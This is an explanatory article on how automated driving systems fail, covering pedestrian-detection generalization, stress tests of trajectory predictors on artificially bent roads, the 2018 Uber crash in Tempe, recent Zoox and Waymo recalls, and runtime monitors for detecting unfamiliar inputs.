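Engineers can write a power grid's limits as equations and adjust a neural network's set-points until they satisfy those equations. A car's safe limits are harder to write this way because they depend on which objects are nearby and how they will move. Many automated driving systems therefore divide the work into perception, which estimates what is around the car; trajectory prediction, which forecasts where each road user will be over the next few seconds; and planning, which chooses the car's own path and speed.

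An error at any of these stages can cause a crash. The system may miss a cyclist, detect her but wrongly expect her to ride straight on, or forecast her turn correctly but brake too late. These failures can look the same from outside, so investigators need the car's internal records to tell them apart.

### Detecting pedestrians in new conditions

In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how many pedestrians a network would miss in new conditions before anyone used it there. They ran an unmodified object detector, Faster R-CNN, on images from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of street scenes from across the United States labelled by weather, time of day and type of road. They measured recall, here the share of pedestrians that the network detects.

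Their method divides the test images into contexts, such as "dark city street". If *g*(*c*) is the share of pedestrians the network misses in context *c*, and *p*(*c*) is how often pedestrians will appear in that context in the new domain, then

$$\text{predicted miss rate} = \sum_{c} p(c)\, g(c)$$

Suppose a network misses 20% of pedestrians in bright images and 50% in dark ones. If 20% of the pedestrians in the test set appear in dark images, the network misses 26% overall. If 90% of the pedestrians on a night route appear in dark images, the formula predicts that the network will miss 47% there. Engineers only need to estimate how often each context occurs on the new route to make this prediction, without labelled images from it.

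More detailed contexts describe the conditions better but leave fewer test examples in each. The team therefore ranked the available features by how much information each gave about the network's misses and kept the best three: the brightness of the image, whether the person was in the road, and the type of street. Weather was not among the top six, perhaps because brightness already captures part of its effect. Ten levels of brightness, two positions and three street types gave 60 contexts. The team assumed that the network would miss every person in any context missing from the test images.

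The predictions were tested on 70,000 other images from the same collection, divided by time of day and pedestrian group size. Recall ranged from 47% to 87%, so in the worst conditions the network missed more than half the pedestrians. The predictions were within 2.5 percentage points of the measured recall for people outside the road and within 5 points for people in it, except for large groups in the road at night, which appeared in only one image.

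Recall was about 20 points higher for people in the road, who tend to be closer to the camera and to the centre of the image. But only 484 of the 11,653 pedestrians in the test set were in the road, so the estimates are based on the least data for the people whom it is most dangerous to miss.

The formula assumes that the network does equally well in a given context wherever the car is, but this did not hold on other datasets. The formula's predictions were mostly off by about 10 points on JAAD, a set of driving videos from North America and Europe, and Cityscapes, a set of images from German cities. The network did better than predicted on JAAD but worse on Cityscapes, even though the Cityscapes images all show daytime streets in fair weather. The cameras and their mounting differed from the first dataset, and the 60 contexts do not cover such differences.

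These recall figures do not apply directly to robotaxis, which usually combine cameras with radar and lidar (laser-based distance measurement). But poor visibility is still a problem for some systems on the road. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine crashes involving Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust. One killed a pedestrian. The software is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for its cameras, but in the crashes reviewed by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), it gave no warning until immediately before impact. An update that Tesla released after the death would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was still investigating, so the cause of the crashes is not yet established.

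### What makes a forecast impossible

A forecast can contradict the physics of the vehicle, the presence of other objects or the layout of the road. Tyre grip, for example, limits how sharply a car can turn at a given speed. On a flat road with friction coefficient μ, the smallest possible radius at speed *v* is

$$R_{\min} = \frac{v^2}{\mu g}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.7, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) cannot turn in a radius smaller than about 58 metres, so a forecast with a 20-metre turn at that speed is impossible. A parked car that drifts sideways in the forecast also breaks the limits of the vehicle.

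Forecasts that are possible individually can also be impossible together. For example, a network may predict that two cars will cross the same point in a junction at the same moment and both continue undisturbed, as if they could pass through each other rather than collide.

A forecast that leaves the drivable area is a weaker sign of error, because cars do sometimes run off the road. But they almost never do in recordings of ordinary traffic, so an off-road forecast nearly always means that the network has failed to use the map. Researchers can count such forecasts automatically.

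### Bending the road in recorded scenes

In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) altered the shape of the road in recorded scenes and counted how often forecasts left the road. Earlier tests had mostly changed the behaviour of the vehicles. *Stay on Track* (2023) points out that the results of such tests are hard to interpret. If a car swerves within its lane, a forecast that it will enter the opposite lane may be reasonable, but a forecast that goes straight on across the verge when the road turns is clearly bad.

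The scenes came from Argoverse, which covers 290 kilometres of lanes in Pittsburgh and Miami. A network receives a map and two seconds of each vehicle's movement, then forecasts the next three seconds. Bahari and colleagues left the road unchanged up to five metres ahead of the car and shifted every later point sideways. In one of their examples, the shift at a distance *d* beyond that border is

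$$f(d) = \begin{cases} 0.002\,d^3 & 0 \le d \le 10 \\ 2 + 0.6\,(d-10) & d > 10 \end{cases}$$

with all distances in metres. After ten metres, the road has moved two metres to the side, and from there it runs straight at about 31 degrees to its old direction. The car's recorded movement lies before the bend, so it gives no hint of the turn. The team also used double bends and wavy roads.

To keep the scenes realistic, they slowed the recorded car down if it was approaching faster than the tyre-grip limit. The tightest part of the example bend has a radius of about 12.7 metres, which a car can take at no more than about 34 km/h.

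For each scene, the team tried 60 altered roads and kept the one where the most forecast points fell off the road. They tested three leading prediction networks and a rule-based predictor, which steers a simple model of a car along the centre of its lane.

| Predictor | Original scenes with an off-road forecast | Single bend | Double bend | Wavy road | Worst of all shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
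| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| Rule-based | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 66% for LaneGCN is the share of scenes in which at least one altered road produced an off-road forecast. The search looked for the hardest road each time, so the figure does not mean that LaneGCN fails on two-thirds of real bends. The rule-based predictor stayed on the road throughout, which shows that a car could have followed these roads. It isn't necessarily better at forecasting ordinary traffic, because drivers also change lanes and cut corners.

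The networks made few off-road forecasts in the original scenes, and Bahari and colleagues found that errors in the dataset's maps explained more than 90% of them. Someone who looked only at those scenes would have concluded that the networks had learned to follow roads almost perfectly.

They suspect that the networks learned to continue a vehicle's past movement instead. In most training scenes, the past movement already shows where the vehicle is going, so continuing it and following the road give nearly the same forecast, much like the competing rules for the reactor. On the altered roads, the two forecasts differ. The team calls this explanation speculative, but the networks do seem to share a weakness, since roads that misled LaneGCN also misled DATF in 82% of cases and WIMP in 61%.

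To check that such roads exist, the team searched 20,000 map squares from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for those most similar to the altered scenes. In all four places, they found real locations where LaneGCN predicted a path off the road. These are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how common such locations are.

After retraining with ten further passes through a mixture of original and altered scenes, the share of altered scenes in which LaneGCN's forecasts left the road fell from 66% to 46%. Its average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 metres. The test roads had the same three types of shape as the added training roads, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on other layouts. When the team tried merging lanes, the forecasts left the road in 14% of scenes.

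*Stay on Track* gets a larger improvement by changing the coordinates. A Frenet frame describes a position by its distance along a lane and its offset to the side, so a forecast such as "30 metres further on, 0.2 metres to the left" bends with the road. Adding a wrapper that uses these coordinates to prediction networks reduced off-road forecasts by more than 90% on the same test. The method depends on having the right lane. If the map is out of date and still shows a lane that roadworks have closed, the forecast will follow the closed lane.

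Keeping forecasts on the road also does not prevent other impossible motions, such as the infeasible accelerations and turns that the traffic predictor HPTR forecasts.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data, which show how the system classified her and predicted her path.

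| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
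| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Uber's system detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. Braking to a stop from 44 mph takes less than three seconds at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum that the software allowed. But until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system did not predict that she would be in the car's lane.

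The forecasts went wrong because the software discarded an object's tracking history, the record of its earlier positions, whenever the object's classification changed. The software based its forecasts on this history and on the object's typical goal. After each change, it treated the woman as a new object, usually a stationary one, although she was walking the whole time. When a label lasted for more than one measurement, the software assumed the usual goal for that label, so it expected a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in the left lane to travel along that lane.

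At ordinary walking speed, a person takes about three seconds to cross a lane as wide as those in Tempe. A forecast that simply assumed the pedestrian would keep moving the same way would probably have placed her in the car's path in time, however the software classified her.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could in principle have predicted such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

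At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator. When the delay ended, the software calculated that the braking it was permitted to use could not prevent the collision. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

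The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. Police thought the car could brake at 0.92 *g* on that road, which would stop it from 43.2 mph in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore just have prevented the crash, if we ignore the fraction of a second that brakes take to build up. But Uber's software also limited how quickly deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph even without the one-second delay.

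The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's design disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The operator was the last safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars, rarely checking on operators and having an inadequate safety culture.

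Neural networks usually do this kind of classification, so the changing labels are the most likely sign that a network erred in the crash. The NTSB says the labels came from a perception process that combined several sensors. Engineers had written the rules about tracking history, crosswalks and braking, and better rules could have made the unstable labels mostly harmless. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the revised system would, by the company's own estimate, have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

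### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Recent recall filings give less detail than the Tempe investigation, but some identify the stage that failed. One concerns a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 between a passenger car and an unoccupied robotaxi built by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox. The car had edged towards the robotaxi's lane from the side. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would continue, but the car stopped. Nobody was hurt.

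NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause, in Zoox's words, as an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other car's behaviour at speeds over 40 mph. The planner chose a path that suited the prediction and could not respond in time when it proved wrong. The prediction was plausible, since a car creeping out of a driveway often pulls out. If it had also given reasonable weight to the car not pulling out, the planner might have braked earlier.

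NHTSA (2025) attributes another Zoox recall that month to a failure to perceive someone lying on the ground right beside the vehicle, at certain locations and at speeds below 0.5 metres per second. A robotaxi that starts moving in that situation could injure the person.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo did not state a root cause, so it is unclear why the car continued. Better detection of water would not have been enough, because the decision to drive on after detecting it was also wrong. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive when the risk of flooding was higher.

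### Larger fleets, simulation and pretrained models

Developers disagree about whether more data and larger models will eventually remove failures in rare scenes. The best argument that they will is that developers can pool experience from a whole fleet. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million miles, a single car driving 100 miles a day would meet it about once every 274 years. A fleet of 3,871 such cars, the number in one of Waymo's 2026 recalls, would meet it about every 26 days, and developers could then correct the software in every car.

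On 20 June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, then braked hard and stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox found no other event of this kind in its data, and all 105 affected vehicles had updated software by 15 July. Human drivers do not learn from one another's mistakes this quickly. The filing does not show how well the update works on the next fire, which may look quite different.

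Waymo's trouble with roadworks suggests that a correction may not work in similar scenes. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to giving priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Because the cars ran the same system, they could repeat the same mistake.

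Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. They stopped for buses with flashing red lights but sometimes drove on before the lights were off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Austin school district said violations continued after software updates, with five in November and another on 1 December, as reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. School buses are common, so a lack of encounters does not explain the failures.

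These incidents show that large fleets still fail in such scenes, but not how often. The filings omit how many construction zones or buses the cars handled correctly. Human drivers make the same mistakes. A growing fleet will also report more incidents even if each car becomes safer.

Simulation can create scenes before a fleet encounters them. It is especially useful once engineers know what to look for. Within two days of the Las Vegas crash, Zoox had used simulation and other analysis to establish that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. Unknown failures are harder to find because someone has to decide what to vary. Bahari and colleagues found such failures by bending roads, and retraining on the bent roads only partly solved the problem.

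Another proposal is to replace the separate stages with one end-to-end network that maps sensor data directly to a planned path, and to pretrain it on a much wider collection of images and text. Such a network may recognise smoke or a flood even if no test car has driven into one. It would also have no hand-written rule like the one that discarded the tracking history in Tempe. However, the Tempe investigators could locate the fault because the system recorded a label and a forecast at each moment, and an end-to-end network may produce neither. The recall filings describe the cars' behaviour but not how their networks work, so they cannot show whether a pretrained model would have done better.

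Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The system's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and more trips alone would not have changed that. The evidence supports the claim that operating at scale helps developers find failures sooner and correct them across a fleet, but it does not yet show that new failures eventually stop appearing.

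Comparing crash rates also cannot show whether a fleet's developers have solved the problem of rare scenes. Such a study compares the fleet's crashes per million miles with those of human drivers, so common crashes dominate the result. Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, and unfamiliar scenes cause 5% of the crashes that remain. Eliminating all of those would improve the reduction only from 80% to 81%.

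Fatal crashes are so rare that even comparing overall rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. If the crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, *n* miles without one show with 95% confidence only that a fleet's rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it does better. If one mile in 100,000 passes through a freeway construction zone, only 3,000 of those miles would test the cars there.

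The software also changes during those miles, so earlier results may not apply to the current version. Waymo made its cars safer when it kept them off freeways or away from roads likely to flood, but a crash rate measured under those restrictions applies only to the remaining roads and weather.

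## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Developers cannot collect data on every situation in advance, so many systems use a type of runtime monitor that checks whether each input resembles the training data. The monitor doesn't need the correct output, so it can raise an alarm before anyone could tell whether the network was wrong.

### A score, a threshold and an alarm

Nearly all of these monitors use the same procedure as the anomaly detectors for water plants. Engineers choose a score that should be higher for stranger inputs and set the alarm threshold so that only a small share of held-out familiar examples score above it. This controls the false alarm rate as long as familiar inputs keep the same distribution. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses is much harder to control because it depends on inputs engineers have not collected.

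Some inputs cause errors although they resemble the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, from the part of that domain its model covers. Their example is a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that the data did cover, because of the training settings engineers chose. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign and some chance of catching the rare one. It will probably miss the sign the detector failed to learn, because images of that sign resemble the training data.

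### Scores from a classifier's outputs

The cheapest score for a classifier is its own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating an input as unfamiliar if its highest softmax confidence is low. Written as a score that rises with strangeness, this is

$$s(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the confidence in class *k*.

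Even if a network is very confident about inputs far from its training data, its confidence can still help detect them if it is usually higher for familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, but it was more confident about most real digits, and using confidence to tell the two apart gave an AUC of 0.90. Confidence was much less useful when the difference was subtle. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on words from blogs, and the AUC was only 0.61.

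Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called this method a baseline that is not easy to beat. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) uses it as a baseline for images of faults, where low confidence may indicate an unlabelled type of fault.

The softmax depends only on the gaps between class scores, so it discards their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that information by calculating an energy from the class scores $f_k$:

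$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

The constant *T* is usually 1, and higher energy suggests that the input is less like the training data. Suppose one image gives three classes the scores 12, 4 and 3, and another gives them 8, 0 and −1. The gaps between the scores are the same, so the confidence is 99.95% for both images, but the energies are about −12 and −8.

Liu and colleagues tested both scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then tested the scores on six other collections. On average, the confidence score accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy score accepted 33%. The average AUC was only slightly higher for the energy score, at 0.919 compared with 0.909, and the energy score had a lower AUC on two of the six collections.

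They also argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs. The example with two images suggests a weakness in this argument. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax confidences, so adding the same number to every class score changes the energy but not the loss. Energy can also fail for inputs far from the training data. If at least one class score keeps rising as the input to a ReLU network moves farther away, the energy falls without limit and the input looks more and more familiar.

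Further training can widen the difference in energy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their network on familiar photographs and a large set of other images, penalising high energy for the familiar photographs and low energy for the rest. The share of unfamiliar images accepted fell to 3.3%. However, this approach needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, and a car may encounter something unlike the examples its developers chose.

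Some classes receive higher scores than others on all familiar data, whatever the image shows, so an ordinary picture of a low-scoring class can have a higher energy than a strange picture of a high-scoring class. A more recent method, *TriScore* (2026), corrects for this by subtracting each class's average score before calculating the energy. It then combines the result with two other signals.

All these scores require a classifier. A network that outputs a glucose forecast or a steering angle has no class scores, so its monitor has to use the input, the network's internal values, or an estimate of the output's uncertainty, such as a prediction interval.

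### Distance from the training examples

The last layers of a network turn each input into a list of numbers called features. A monitor can measure how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training examples. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), early methods assumed that the features form a mixture of normal distributions and used the Mahalanobis distance. If *h*(*x*) is the list of features, $\mu_k$ is its average for class *k* and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, the score is

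$$d(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_k)}$$

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for which combinations of features are normal. Suppose there is one class and two features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which usually rise and fall together (their correlation is 0.95). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.0 and 12.6 because the features rarely move in opposite directions.

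If the features do not follow a normal distribution, engineers can use the distance to the nearest training examples instead. This assumes no particular distribution, but the monitor has to store and search the examples. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) timed such a search over 8,160 camera images. It took about 2.1 seconds to check each new image, but their camera delivered one every 0.05 seconds.

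They conclude that the method cannot handle inputs of this size, but they compared whole images, each with 150,528 pixel values. If a network summarised each image in 512 features, the search would need about 300 times less arithmetic and might well be fast enough.

Another option is to train a separate network for the purpose. Deep support vector data description, or SVDD, trains a network φ to map all familiar inputs close to a fixed point *c*. The score is then

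$$\alpha(x) = \lVert \varphi(x) - c \rVert^2$$

and the monitor stores only the network and the point.

All distance methods depend on what information the features preserve, and nothing in training makes a network preserve details that do not help with its original task. A network trained to estimate the distance to the car ahead may have features that respond mainly to the rear of a car. If an overturned lorry produces nearly the same features as an empty road, its distance from the training data will be small.

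### Reconstruction errors and neuron activations

Detectors in water plants use an autoencoder's reconstruction error as an anomaly score, and the same error can reveal images unlike the training data. This works only if the autoencoder reconstructs familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones. If it compresses too little, it can learn to copy almost any input. Images with little detail may also be easy to reconstruct, even if the training data contained nothing like them.

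The score can also rise when the scene is familiar. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated drives, this happened because the autoencoder reconstructed a speed limit sign badly. The sign had little to do with the monitored network's task of estimating the distance to the car ahead. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore tried weighting the reconstruction error at each pixel by a saliency map, which estimates how much that pixel affects the network's output. This reduced the sign's effect on the score.

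But a saliency map comes from the network that the monitor is supposed to check. If the network wrongly ignores an unfamiliar object, the map will give that object little weight, and the monitor may miss it too.

Activation monitors look at the neurons inside the network. The simplest kind records the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training data, and raises an alarm when any neuron leaves its range:

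$$h_j(x) < \min_i h_j(x_i) \quad\text{or}\quad h_j(x) > \max_i h_j(x_i) \quad\text{for some neuron } j$$

With *n* independent recorded examples, the probability that a new familiar input takes a given neuron outside its range is at most 2/(*n* + 1). For 512 neurons and 10,000 examples, up to about 10% of familiar inputs could therefore cause an alarm. Engineers can widen the ranges to prevent this, but the monitor will then miss more unfamiliar inputs. The monitor also checks each neuron separately, so it can miss unusual combinations of values. If two neurons behaved like the two correlated features, each would stay within its range at the point (2, −2), and the monitor would accept the input.

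Other activation monitors record which neurons are on and which are off. They raise an alarm if a new pattern differs from every recorded pattern in more than a chosen number of neurons. These monitors take account of combinations of neurons, but there are too many combinations to record. Just 40 neurons have more than a trillion possible patterns, which means that many familiar inputs will produce a pattern that was never recorded. Engineers can allow more differences to avoid false alarms, but this makes the monitor less sensitive.

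The methods also differ in storage and computing time. The table assumes a classifier with ten classes and 512 features, and 8,160 training examples.

| Score | What the monitor stores | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy | A threshold | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Ten averages and a covariance matrix, about 267,000 numbers | A few matrix multiplications |
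| Distance to nearest examples | About 4.2 million numbers | A search through the examples |
| Reconstruction error | A second network | Running that network |
| Activation ranges | 1,024 numbers | 1,024 comparisons |
| Activation patterns | Up to 8,160 patterns of 512 bits | A search for the closest pattern |

### Why unfamiliar images can look more likely

A more direct approach is to estimate how probable each input is. A generative model learns the probability density *p*(*x*) of its training data, so an input with a low density should be unlike that data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this approach can fail badly.

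A generative model called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 and then given photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The results are in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, where $p(x)$ is the density the model assigns to an image $x$. A lower number therefore means a higher density.

| Training data | New images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
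|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST, clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The difference of about 1.1 bits is an average per pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average log-density of the house numbers is about 3,300 bits higher than that of new CIFAR-10 images. A monitor that raised an alarm at low density would accept almost all of the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model, including the variational autoencoder, had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. The problem did not occur when Glow was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

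The explanation is that an input can have a high density and still be very unlikely to occur. Suppose 3,072 pixel values are independent and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where every value is 0, which is a uniform grey image. But such an image almost never occurs, because a typical image has many values some way from 0. A typical image is at a distance of about 55 from the grey one, and this distance rarely varies by more than 2.

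A second collection has the same mean but a variance of 0.5. Its images typically lie about 39 from the centre, so they are almost never confused with the first collection's. But they are closer to the centre, where the first collection's density is higher.

Nalisnick and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this effect. If two collections have the same mean, and we ignore correlations between pixels, the difference in average log-density is

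$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\log p(x)] \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j c_j\left(\sigma^2_{\text{new},j} - \sigma^2_{\text{train},j}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_j$ is the variance of pixel value *j*, and $c_j$ is the curvature of the log-density, which is negative around a peak. If the new collection also has a smaller variance, both factors are negative and the difference is positive. In the invented example, each $c_j$ is −1 and the difference is 768, so the density of a typical image in the second collection is about $e^{768}$ times higher.

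The house numbers do have nearly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance. The approximation is crude, and the full analysis covers only a simplified version of Glow, but it also correctly predicted that density would rise when Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the contrast of images. Fog reduces contrast too, so a monitor of this kind might score a foggy road as more familiar than a clear one.

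One remedy is to raise an alarm when the density is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether the average log-density of a small group of inputs is close to its usual value for the training data. This test would easily separate the two invented collections, but it failed for a Glow model trained on photographs of faces and tested on CIFAR-10, because the model assigned similar densities to both sets of images. Rejecting the CIFAR-10 images would have meant also rejecting new photographs of faces.

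### Combining evidence from several frames

A camera or glucose sensor produces a stream of inputs, and a monitor that checks each one separately can give many false alarms. At 20 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every five seconds on average. A real change, such as heavy rain, usually lasts for many frames, so a monitor can raise an alarm only after several frames look unusual.

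Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use inductive conformal anomaly detection to identify inputs unlike the training data. Engineers split the training data into one set for training the monitor and another for calibration. They calculate a nonconformity score, such as a reconstruction error or an SVDD distance, for every calibration example.

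In operation, the monitor compares the score of each new input with these calibration scores. Its p-value is the share of scores that are at least as large, counting the new one itself:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}\} + 1}{n + 1}$$

If 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new input's score, then *p* = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the probability of a p-value of 0.03 or less is at most 3%. This holds for any nonconformity score, although a poor score will not give unfamiliar inputs small p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos omit the +1 from both the numerator and the denominator. This makes little difference for a large calibration set unless no calibration score is as large as the new input's, in which case their p-value is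 zero.

To combine the frames, the monitor places an imaginary bet that the p-values will be small. It starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it at each frame by

$$\varepsilon\, p^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

where ε lies between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, this is $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$. A p-value of 0.03 multiplies the evidence by about 2.9, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.8 reduces it by 44%. Five frames with *p* = 0.03 raise the evidence to about 200.

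For familiar inputs, whose p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale. If the p-values are also independent, Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of the evidence reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the system runs.

The best value of ε depends on how small the p-values will be, which nobody knows in advance. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore average over all of them:

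$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$$

For the same five frames, this gives about 170, so the monitor loses little by not choosing a value of ε.

### What happens when neighbouring frames are alike

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Video frames do not meet this condition, as independent draws from one distribution would. If an unusual but harmless road sign stays in view for one second, it may produce 20 frames, each with a p-value of 0.03. These frames all show the same sign, but together they raise the evidence to about 1.6 billion.

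Cai and Koutsoukos use two methods to limit this. Their SVDD monitor calculates the evidence only from the last *N* frames. They chose *N* by measuring how strongly the scores of nearby frames correlate. For the simulated braking system, the average correlation fell below 0.1 for spans longer than nine frames, so they used windows of ten or more. Scores of adjacent frames can still be strongly correlated when the average is low, and they acknowledge that the p-values may not be independent.

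The other method uses a variational autoencoder, which can produce several slightly different reconstructions of one frame. Each reconstruction gives its own p-value, so the monitor can calculate the evidence *M* from a single frame. In 2020 they stated that these p-values were independent, but the 2022 paper corrects this, because all the reconstructions depend on the same input. The monitor then adds up the evidence over time:

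$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_t - \delta)$$

The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold τ. The constant δ makes *S* fall back towards zero when the evidence is weak, so a brief disturbance has less effect.

Their results suggest that the theoretical guarantee did not hold. With a 15-frame window and a threshold of 13 on the logarithm of the evidence, the SVDD monitor gave two false alarms in 108 familiar drives, or roughly 15,000 frames. If the logarithm is natural, this threshold corresponds to evidence of about 440,000. With independent and evenly spread p-values, the evidence would exceed that in at most one frame in 440,000. Correlation between frames probably explains most of the difference, although omitting the added 1s from the p-value formula also inflates the evidence.

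Leakage between the training and calibration sets can also cause false alarms. If engineers shuffle the frames of one drive before splitting them between the two sets, the monitor's network may give the calibration frames unusually low scores, and ordinary frames from another drive will look abnormal by comparison.

### Tests on simulated and recorded driving

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitors on a simulated car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. One network estimates the distance from camera images and another controls the brakes. The training images contained little or no rain. In some test drives, the rain gradually increased beyond the training range. It affected only the images, not the car's grip. In one of these drives, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres and the car crashed, whereas the average error on ordinary test images was 0.56 metres.

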